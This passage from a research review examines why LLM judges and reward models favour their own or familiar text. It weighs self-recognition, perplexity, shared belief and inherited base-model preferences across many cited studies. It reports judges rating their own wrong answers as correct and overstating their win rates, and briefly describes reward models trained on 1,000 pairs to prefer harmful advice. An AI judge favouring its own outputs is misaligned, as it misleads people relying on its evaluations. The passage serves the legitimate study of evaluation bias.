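If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 and raises the relevance score by 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.02 per unit of perplexity. Wang and colleagues made 18 estimates, one for each of six retrievers on each of three collections. Sixteen were negative, as the explanation predicts, and ten of those were statistically significant. Neither positive estimate was significant. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak, but a small difference in score can change which document comes first.

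As a possible explanation for the effect, Wang and colleagues note that developers build these retrievers from models trained to predict missing words. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that changes to a document's internal representation that make its words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. The proof covers retrievers that compare a query and a document by averaging their representations, which is not how a judge reaches a verdict. They also measured perplexity with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, rather than with each retriever.

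The causal estimate depends on the assumption that a rewrite by a language model affects the relevance score only through perplexity. But rewriting also changes vocabulary, sentence structure and sometimes clarity. If any of these affects the score directly, the formula still attributes the whole difference to perplexity. The temperature experiment avoids part of this problem because the same model rewrote every version. Human annotators found that the meaning hardly changed, but small changes in wording could still have affected the scores.

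## Testing whether style or self-recognition explains it

If self-recognition explains the preference, a judge should favour its own text more as it gets better at recognising it, and less as it gets worse. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Training a judge to recognise its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues took 2,000 news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and used summaries of them by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed each model its own summary and another of the same article, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of either GPT model.

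They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, using half of the articles in a dataset, and tested them on the other half. Both models passed 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Training on one dataset had the same effect on a second dataset.

Training could have changed something else that affects both self-recognition and self-preference. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They also trained versions that always answered "1" or answered at random. All of these models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the models trained for recognition. The researchers take this as evidence against a side effect of training.

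The question format suggests another explanation. Every task showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so a model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it whatever the question is. If its own summary is longer in 70% of pairs, it will score about 70% for both recognition and self-preference, and fall on the line without recognising anything. A model trained for recognition could likewise keep picking its own summary when asked which one is better. Some trained models did carry the format over to a different task, producing only the characters "1" and "2" when asked to write a summary.

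Panickssery and colleagues also considered whether the models recognised their summaries because the summaries were better. If training had improved a model's writing, judges should have preferred its new summaries to its old ones. With broken summaries excluded, the average preference for the new ones was 0.46, slightly below an even split. This rules out better writing as the cause, but a judge asked which text it wrote might still choose the one it likes more. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models showed no consistent self-recognition and picked the answer that seemed best to them, regardless of who wrote it.

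In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues added labels that named the author of each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2. A claim of authorship can therefore sway some judges, as Chae and colleagues also found, but following a label doesn't show that a judge recognises its own writing.

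Panickssery and colleagues accept that they haven't proved the causal claim, and think that proof would require tools for examining a model's internals. More control tasks would help only up to a point. If a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to notice length will also improve its recognition, and we couldn't tell which of the two caused a rise in self-preference. The link between recognition and preference was also inconsistent at the level of individual pairs of summaries. On XSUM, training on 500 examples raised the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2. They also had no independent measure of quality, and in Roytburg and colleagues' recheck, GPT-4 supported its own losing summaries less than other models' losing summaries.

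### Disagreement over whether models recognise their own text

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes self-recognition as contested. Evidence against it comes from *Know Thyself?* (2025), which tested ten models on text by all ten. When asked whether they had written a text, most models scored below the 90% accuracy they would have reached by always answering no. When asked which of the ten had written it, they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

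Most of those models rarely said yes, which can hide some ability to recognise their own text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, it denied writing nearly all of them, but it still rated its own summaries as somewhat more likely to be its own than summaries by people or other models. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), however, Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text on a range of tasks, while the base model did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's internal state that they could adjust to make it claim or deny having written a text. Recognition therefore seems to depend on the model and on how researchers ask.

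### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng made the judge's text harder to recognise. They had five models answer multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 4,200 words, with a short reason for each choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Mahbub and Feng were mainly interested in the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong.

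For these cases, they also asked the judge in a separate prompt which answer it had written. Across 6,669 judgements, choosing an answer as correct correlated at 0.63 with claiming to have written it. If judges had chosen their own answer half the time in response to each prompt, this correlation would mean that the two choices matched in about 82% of cases. The correlation could arise because judges prefer answers they recognise as their own, or because they claim the answers they judged correct.

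To test the first possibility, Mahbub and Feng had Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. The rival's answer stayed as it was. Recognition fell, especially in the stronger models, and the judges chose the rival's correct answer more often. Four further judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer: before | After | Identified its own answer: before | After |
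|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The first two columns of figures cover only harmful cases, and the last two cover all pairs. The improvements are consistent but modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The improvements also don't closely match the loss of recognition. Mistral Small improved the most, even though it seldom identified its own answer to begin with.

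A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, and a fair judge would then rate it lower. To test for this, Mahbub and Feng also had each judge grade edited answers by other models. The edits changed a judge's verdicts much more when the edited answer was its own. OpenAI's o3 found that the edits had little effect on quality. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions, with five people judging each pair. Their 2,500 verdicts showed no difference in quality. A loss of quality is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

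The synonyms removed some correct votes along with the bad ones. Over all pairs with one correct answer, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 percentage points less accurate. Its own answers were correct more often than those of the models it was compared with, so anything that made it less likely to choose them also removed correct votes.

Computer programs allow a stricter control because their style can change without affecting their output. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs for two Llama judges and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose test results changed. In the harmful cases, accuracy rose or stayed the same against all six opponents. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition barely changed (from 13.6% to 14.3%). The percentages suggest a sample of only about 22 pairs, so this result could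 be chance. It would also fit if style affects verdicts without the judge identifying the author.

### Style against belief

If differences in style cause self-preference, removing them should remove the preference. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This had the opposite of the expected effect, as the judges identified their original answer more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

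Mahbub and Feng's explanation is *shared belief*. Once both answers sound like the judge, the remaining difference is the conclusion, and the judge picks the one it agrees with. This would also explain the rise in recognition. After wording both texts, the judge can no longer use style to identify which answer was originally its own, but it can choose the one whose conclusion it would have reached. The recognition question would then partly measure agreement, and so would the correlation of 0.63.

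The paraphrases may also have damaged the rival's answers. A judge that thinks an answer is wrong may summarise its reasoning badly or leave out the best evidence. Humans checked only the synonyms, so we can't rule this out. However, Roytburg and colleagues provide separate evidence for shared belief. When they compared a judge's wrong answer only with other models' identical wrong answers, part of Qwen2.5-72B's excess preference disappeared.

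A judge asked which answer is correct has to rely on what it believes, so preferring a conclusion it believes is hardly a bias in the usual sense. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely without separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs. They suggest aiming instead for a judge that doesn't rely too heavily on its first opinion.

To test style against belief, they swapped the reasons attached to the two options. The three stronger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) moved towards the rival's correct option when it was paired with their own reason. The two weaker judges (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) favoured their own wrong option more strongly when it was paired with the rival's reason.

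Mahbub and Feng take this to mean that strong models recognise their own writing and prefer it even to their own conclusion. This fits their other results. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% when its true rate was 66%, whereas weaker models underrated themselves. In the harmful cases, DeepSeek-V3 was less accurate than the two Llama 4 models, even though it was a better judge overall than Llama 4 Scout.

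However, both groups of judges may have followed the better reasons. Strong models probably write better reasons than most of their rivals, and weak models write worse ones. A judge that ignored authorship and followed the more convincing reason would then move towards its own writing if it was strong and towards its rival's if it was weak. Third-party judges could test this by grading the same swapped pairs. If they moved in the same direction, the quality of the reasons would be the more likely cause.

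### Programs that the judge claims as its own

Pombal and colleagues looked for the connection without changing any text. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then divided each judge's own outputs by its reply. For both groups they recalculated their self-preference ratio, in which 1 means no bias:

| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge said the output was its own (95% interval) | Ratio when it said it was not |
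|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |

The programming result is the clearest evidence in these studies that recognition and self-preference go together. Judges gave too much credit to programs they identified as their own. When they failed to recognize a program they had written, they judged it more harshly than other models' programs.

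The ratio of 0.72 is also a reason to doubt the direction of causation. If recognition were the only influence, judges would treat their own unrecognised programs like another model's, and the ratio would be about 1. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the judges disowned programs they thought were bad. Similarly, a judge that overlooks a bug may both claim the program and pass it because it thinks the program is good. One way to check would be to look at other models' programs that the judge wrongly claimed. If judges give extra credit to programs they believe they wrote, those programs should get it too.

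The gap was much smaller on IFEval, and the intervals overlap. The figures also pool nine judges, and some may have identified far more outputs as their own than others did, so part of each gap could come from differences in the mix of judges. As in the perplexity analysis, the nine didn't include GPT-5.

### Giving both answers the same style

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues tested style without asking judges about authorship. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They again measured bias by subtracting a panel's win rate from the judge's, but took DeepSeek-V3 off the panel for this experiment.

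| Judge | Style after rewriting | Bias before (points) | Bias after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Bias fell by 30% to 62%, which suggests that both wording and something else contribute to it. But poor judging can produce a similar drop for the weaker model in a pair. A judge that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives it a win rate of 31%, its measured bias is 19 points even though it has no preference. If DeepSeek-V3 then improves the weaker model's answers while rewriting them, and the panel's win rate for them rises to 43%, the measured bias falls to 7 points. Poor judging can't explain the smaller drop for the two larger models, because random choice would make a model that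 usually wins look biased against itself.

Chen and colleagues checked whether rewriting preserved the content by comparing numerical representations of the answers before and after. The representations largely overlapped on a two-dimensional plot. Such a plot can show that an answer still covers the same topic, but it probably wouldn't show a corrected fact or a clearer argument.

In their second experiment, they changed the judges by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data. Sharing training data probably made the models more alike in style, but also in their opinions and in which text they could easily predict. The experiment therefore suggests that training data is a source of self-preference,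 but does not show which of these effects is responsible.

Chen and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a network gives to each earlier token. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its chat version each gave their own answers more attention than the other model gave them. But both gave more attention to the chat version's answers than to the base model's, so attention may depend on an answer's quality as well as on which model wrote it.

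### A preference for AI writing in general

Some of what looks like self-preference may be a preference for the way chatbots write. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge stories it had not written. People on a Reddit forum wrote 100 of them, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 wrote 20 each. Llama and 115 people graded the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them.

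The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities. People did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but since the judge wrote none of the stories, a preference for typical AI style describes it better. The average scores also show that the contrast is less uniform than the counts of 11 and 2 suggest:

| Quality | AI stories' lead in people's scores | AI stories' lead in the judge's scores |
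|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Overall creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The AI stories' lead over the human stories in overall creativity was almost the same for people and for the judge. The lead was significant only for the judge, whose scores hardly varied. The judge gave every AI story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90. Because so many scores were at the top of the scale, its real preference could be larger than these differences show. On novelty, fluency and authenticity, the judge clearly favoured the AI stories more than people did.

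People and the judge may not have read the same texts. Most participants were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian saw an AI's wording, which could have hidden part of the difference in style. The human and AI stories were also written in response to different prompts.

The judge tended to give lower scores to stories with higher perplexity on all 11 qualities, including novelty and surprise. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was positive but very weak, and the judge's scores for those stories varied too little to conclude much from this. Part of the overall correlation may therefore just reflect the difference between human and AI writing.

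A judge that likes AI style in general would overrate its own answers against human ones, but it would overrate them against another chatbot's only if it also found its own style more familiar. Nik Khah and Bahreini separated familiarity with chatbot style in general from familiarity with one family's style. For each story, they calculated how much easier it was for a trained model to predict than for that model's own base version. They then did the same with a model from the other family and subtracted the result. The two families' scores had correlations of 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's, which points to a common chatbot style. But some of the familiarity was specific to each family. It made up 0.69 nats of the 1.02-nat difference between the least and most familiar stages of training for OLMo-2, and 0.26 of 0.57 nats for Zephyr. So a judge could have a reason to prefer its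 own family's style to that of other chatbots, but the experiments didn't test whether any judge does.

### How recognition may depend on perplexity

A model could recognise its own text because that text is easy for it to predict. Low perplexity might then lead to recognition, which leads to a high score, or it might cause recognition and preference separately. Most of the results above fit either explanation.

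*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain five chat models were about the next token as they read answers by all five to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. This difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, grew with size, and was missing from the base models tested. The paper traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, given the model's previous prediction. Changing that signal changed the model's uncertainty about what came next.

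A judge would need such a signal to use ease of prediction as evidence of quality. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test whether the signal affects verdicts, but they found that models use a different mechanism when asked directly whether they wrote the words in their reply. Asking "Did you write this?" may therefore miss the kind of recognition that matters for judging. This could be why Mistral Small responded to the synonyms even though it rarely identified its own answers.

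The synonym experiment is especially hard to interpret because swapping words makes a text harder to predict as well as harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng got the idea from AI-text detectors that rely on changes in perplexity. An edit tends to raise the perplexity of a model's own text more than that of someone else's. The third-party check doesn't separate the two explanations, because if judges prefer low-perplexity text, edits should also matter most when the text is the judge's own. Restyling a program raises the same problem, as does having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers, which probably makes them more equally unfamiliar to the judge.

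The paraphrasing experiment is harder to explain by perplexity alone. Putting the rival's answer into the judge's words should have made it easier for the judge to predict, and so more likely to be chosen, but the judges became more likely to reject it. A conclusion that differed from the judge's own might still have been hard for it to predict, and Mahbub and Feng didn't measure perplexity.

Pombal and colleagues measured both perplexity and self-recognition for the same nine judges but analysed them separately. A more direct test would compare programs written by the same judge that have equal perplexity and equally subtle bugs. If recognition has an effect of its own, the judge should give more undue credit to the programs it recognises. If the undue credit is the same either way, recognition probably adds nothing to what perplexity already explains.

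## What a reward model takes from the language model it is built on

A reward model might prefer answers written by its base model, or any text to which the base model would assign a high probability. It has no text of its own to favour, because it doesn't generate any.

### From predicting tokens to scoring answers

The small layer that developers add to make a reward model takes the place of the one that gave a probability for every possible next token, about 128,000 of them for Llama 3. The new layer has a single output. It multiplies each number in the last token's internal state, h, by a weight and adds up the results:

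r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training on preference pairs has to set these weights from scratch, while the rest of the network starts from the base model.

Some of this inheritance is useful. For the benchmark *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several bases on the same two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B picked the correct maths answer out of four 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama-based model did better on safety questions, scoring 89.6% against 79.8%. Reward models with different bases may therefore disagree because they differ in ability as well as in preferences.

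### Changing only the base model

An audit for inherited preferences has to hold everything else fixed:

1. Choose base models of similar size and ability.
2. Train a reward model from each, using the same preference pairs and settings.
3. Have every reward model score the same answers, including some by each base model.
4. Turn the scores for each prompt into ranks.
5. Compare the ranks that different reward models give to the same answer.

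The fourth step is necessary because reward models use very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), ten reward models scored the same one-word answers, and one model's scores averaged 16.6 while another's averaged −30.4. The fifth step cancels differences in quality, as it did in Awuni and colleagues' comparison of judges from different families.

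Malik and colleagues made this comparison with 977 prompts and answers from eight models. Their reward models were built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama). Reward models with each base ranked answers from that base model or its family higher than the other reward models did. Malik and colleagues call the preference "slight", but it was statistically significant and held within each set of training data. The training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preferences, which include answers by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork preferences did.

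This is good evidence that the base model affects a reward model's scores, but it doesn't show that reward models give higher scores to text in their base model's style. A reward model may also inherit its base model's errors, and so fail to penalize them.

The size of the effect is hard to compare with self-preference in prompted judges, because Malik and colleagues show it only as bars on a chart of ranks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also ranked eight answers per question, and found that judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high on average. Awuni and colleagues' judges instead graded only answers from related models, and favored their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

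Other estimates for prompted judges are smaller. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. The same five models had written the AI descriptions and made the choices. After adjusting for how much all five models liked each writer's text and for each chooser's general preference for AI text, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design could reliably detect only advantages above about 3.4 points. The general preference for AI text was far larger, and every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time. The slight preference in reward models is therefore within the range found for prompted judges, probably towards the lower end.

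### Common words and high scores

Christian and colleagues' 2025 study looked for a simpler trace of pretraining. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of the ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They did the same for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", then tested whether words that are more common in English received higher scores. The effect resembles mere exposure in people, but much of it disappeared once they controlled for how positive or negative each word was:

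| Question | Models in which common words scored significantly higher | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words are more common than negative ones, as Zajonc's word counts also showed. They are better answers to the first two questions, so common words would score higher there even if frequency had no effect. Good answers to "the worst thing ever" are negative and therefore rarer, which would tend to make common words score lower. Eight models still score common words higher on this question, which is the strongest result in the table.

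Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit the preference for common words from their base models. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the base model while holding the preference data fixed. If the answers that labellers chose contained more common words than those they rejected, a reward model could have learned the preference from them.

The same ten models show why an audit needs controlled training. On its own, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. When the analysis also included the models' leaderboard positions, position accounted for most of the similarity and the base model added little. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked highest of the ten, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position were hard to separate.

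### "Freedom" and "Love"

One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. On a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored forms of "freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was part of a pattern. They used a dictionary of words for two dimensions psychologists call agency and communion. Agency covers a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion covers relationships ("friends", "love"). Ten leading reward models ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

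For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, so the rankings depended on what the words meant as answers, not on a fixed preference for certain words. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

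Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For Gemma-based models, the averages were five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed for negative questions. This was true of both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so the difference existed before anyone trained either model on preferences.

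### The difference between two models as a reward

A formula from reinforcement learning makes it possible to describe this difference as a reward. When developers train a policy, they usually reward high scores but penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. If π_old is the starting model, π_new the trained policy and λ the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − λ log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) ]

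over the answers y that the policy writes to prompts x. The average of the log ratio is known as the KL divergence. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x)

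The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. The formula applies to any two models, even if neither came from the other. The log ratio of their probabilities is an *implicit reward*, the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

Suppose the first model gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and "Freedom" 0.1, and the second gives "Love" 0.2 and "Freedom" 0.5. With λ = 1, the log ratio is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for "Freedom" and log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for "Love". The implicit reward is therefore 2.71 higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

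The log ratio can be misleadingly high for very unlikely tokens. If a meaningless token goes from a probability of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, its log ratio is 9.2, much higher than that of "Freedom", although both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" scores 0.48, "Love" −0.44 and the meaningless token almost zero. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

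They then calculated the weighted score for moving from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Measured by the implicit reward, this difference is among the largest between the two families' answers to the question. The implicit reward uses the same kind of probabilities as the word rankings, so it isn't independent evidence that reward models inherit the difference. That claim depends on training reward models from both bases.

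### How much preference data reduces the gap

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either the roughly 77,000 pairs in the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token.

With the Skywork data, the gap in agency and communion between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but the gap remained.

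More data helped narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, because every model went through its data twice. But the Skywork models stopped converging well before their training ended, which suggests that new pairs matter more than extra steps.

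The figure of 100,000 doesn't apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still showed a gap with the Llama-based model after training on 106,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models also showed a striking gap, after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method was designed to preserve the network's ability to write text, and may have preserved its leanings as well. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, so training all the weights might remove more of the gap.

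A small amount of training can also reverse inherited preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained to prefer harmful answers with only 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. Before this training, the language model gave the harmful answer a higher probability in 25% of 799 test pairs. The reward models scored it higher in 88% of pairs after the medical training and 96% after the financial training. This preference extended to subjects such as law and home safety.

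The two results are compatible if the labels' effect on a preference depends on how directly they bear on it. All of those 1,000 pairs presumably pushed in the same direction, whereas ordinary preference data rarely includes a choice between freedom and love. A mild preference for familiar phrasing could persist for the same reason, unless the data includes pairs in which the less familiar answer is labeled as better.

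### Inherited values and low perplexity

The agency and communion results come from one-word answers, so a Llama-based reward model may not give a high score to an essay that mentions freedom. The 2025 study found similar patterns in longer sequences, but those sequences came from a search for high-scoring strings of tokens, which don't resemble ordinary answers.

The results also don't show that a reward model gives higher scores to text just because its base model assigns that text a high probability. "Freedom" is both more probable under Llama and more rewarded by Llama-based models, but Llama may associate freedom with good things, and both the old output layer and the new one could use that association. Some high-scoring words are hard to explain by probability. The developer's Gemma-based model scored "sonder", an obscure word that a writer coined in 2012, above "wonder" and "hope".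 When the researchers looked at the probabilities from ordinary chat models, the top words were mostly common openings such as "The" and "A".

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the link to probability on full-length answers. They took 4,800 answers to 2,400 real user prompts and measured how predictable each was to ten language models. From each model's figure they subtracted the median for the other nine, which leaves how much *more* predictable the answer was to that model than to the rest. They then correlated this with the scores of five reward models. If reward models favour text that suits their base model, each should have its highest correlation with its own base. The own-base figures are in bold:

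| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | **0.19** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.17 | **0.06** | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.10 | 0.15 | **−0.05** | 0.37 |
| Allen Institute, built on Llama 3.1 8B | **0.11** | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

All four, and an older fifth reward model, had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, which was not the base of any of them. The models in the first two rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because Skywork trained both with the same process. The Llama-based model's correlation is 0.02 higher than the Qwen-based model's, both on text that suits Llama and on text that suits Qwen3 8B. There is therefore no sign that a reward model favors text that suits its own base, though each correlation is uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03.

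Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favor particular models' styles from their preference data. Quality could also contribute, because answers to which Qwen2.5 7B assigns especially high probability may be better. Either way, the slight preference that Malik and colleagues found probably doesn't come from a strong preference for text that is especially likely under the base model. But subtracting the median removes whatever is predictable to all ten models, so this test can't rule out a preference for low-perplexity text in general.

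A comparison across languages gives mixed evidence on that. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages and measured each answer's total surprise under the language model that the reward model was built on. Languages with higher total surprise received *higher* scores, with a correlation of 0.81, and English scored lowest. A preference for probable text would predict the opposite. However, less familiar languages also break into more tokens, so the average surprise per token, which perplexity is based on, hardly differed between languages. Within a single language, chat answers with more total surprise mostly scored lower, as a preference for probable text would predict. But total surprise also rises with length, so these reward models may just have preferred shorter answers.

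## What a reward model takes from human and AI labels

Fein and colleagues suspected that reward models learn to favour certain models' styles from their preference data. The labels in that data come from people, AI judges or both, and either can favour familiar text. People may prefer typical text, while an AI judge may prefer text that resembles its own. Christian and colleagues found that more preference data narrowed the gap between reward models built on different base models. But if the labels themselves favour familiar text, a reward model trained on more such labels will only learn that preference more accurately.

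### Typicality bias in human labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, estimated how much people favour typical text at equal quality. They modelled the reward that labellers give to answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model assigns to it, and ε is noise. The weight α is the typicality bias. If α is positive, labellers prefer the more probable of two equally useful answers.

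To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They took correctness as the measure of real usefulness and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which answer people had rated as more helpful. They also fitted all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor:

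| Base model | Pairs | α (± standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 1.83 |

With an α of 0.57, an answer whose average log-probability is higher by 1 has a 64% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. A log-probability difference of 1 is large, because it means the other answer's perplexity is 2.7 times as high. The odds ratios imply that the standard deviation of this difference was about 0.6 among equally correct pairs, and a difference of that size gives the more probable answer a 59% chance. Among all pairs it was about 1.3, which is why the odds ratio is higher there even though α is lower.

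This is strong evidence that people's ratings follow base-model probability at equal correctness, but weaker evidence of bias. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer or more complete, and clear answers may also be more probable. Zhang and colleagues also left length out of the regression. If longer answers have higher average log-probabilities and people prefer them, α includes part of the preference for length.

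The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the fitted weight applies to the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would therefore greatly exaggerate the predicted effect on a trained policy.

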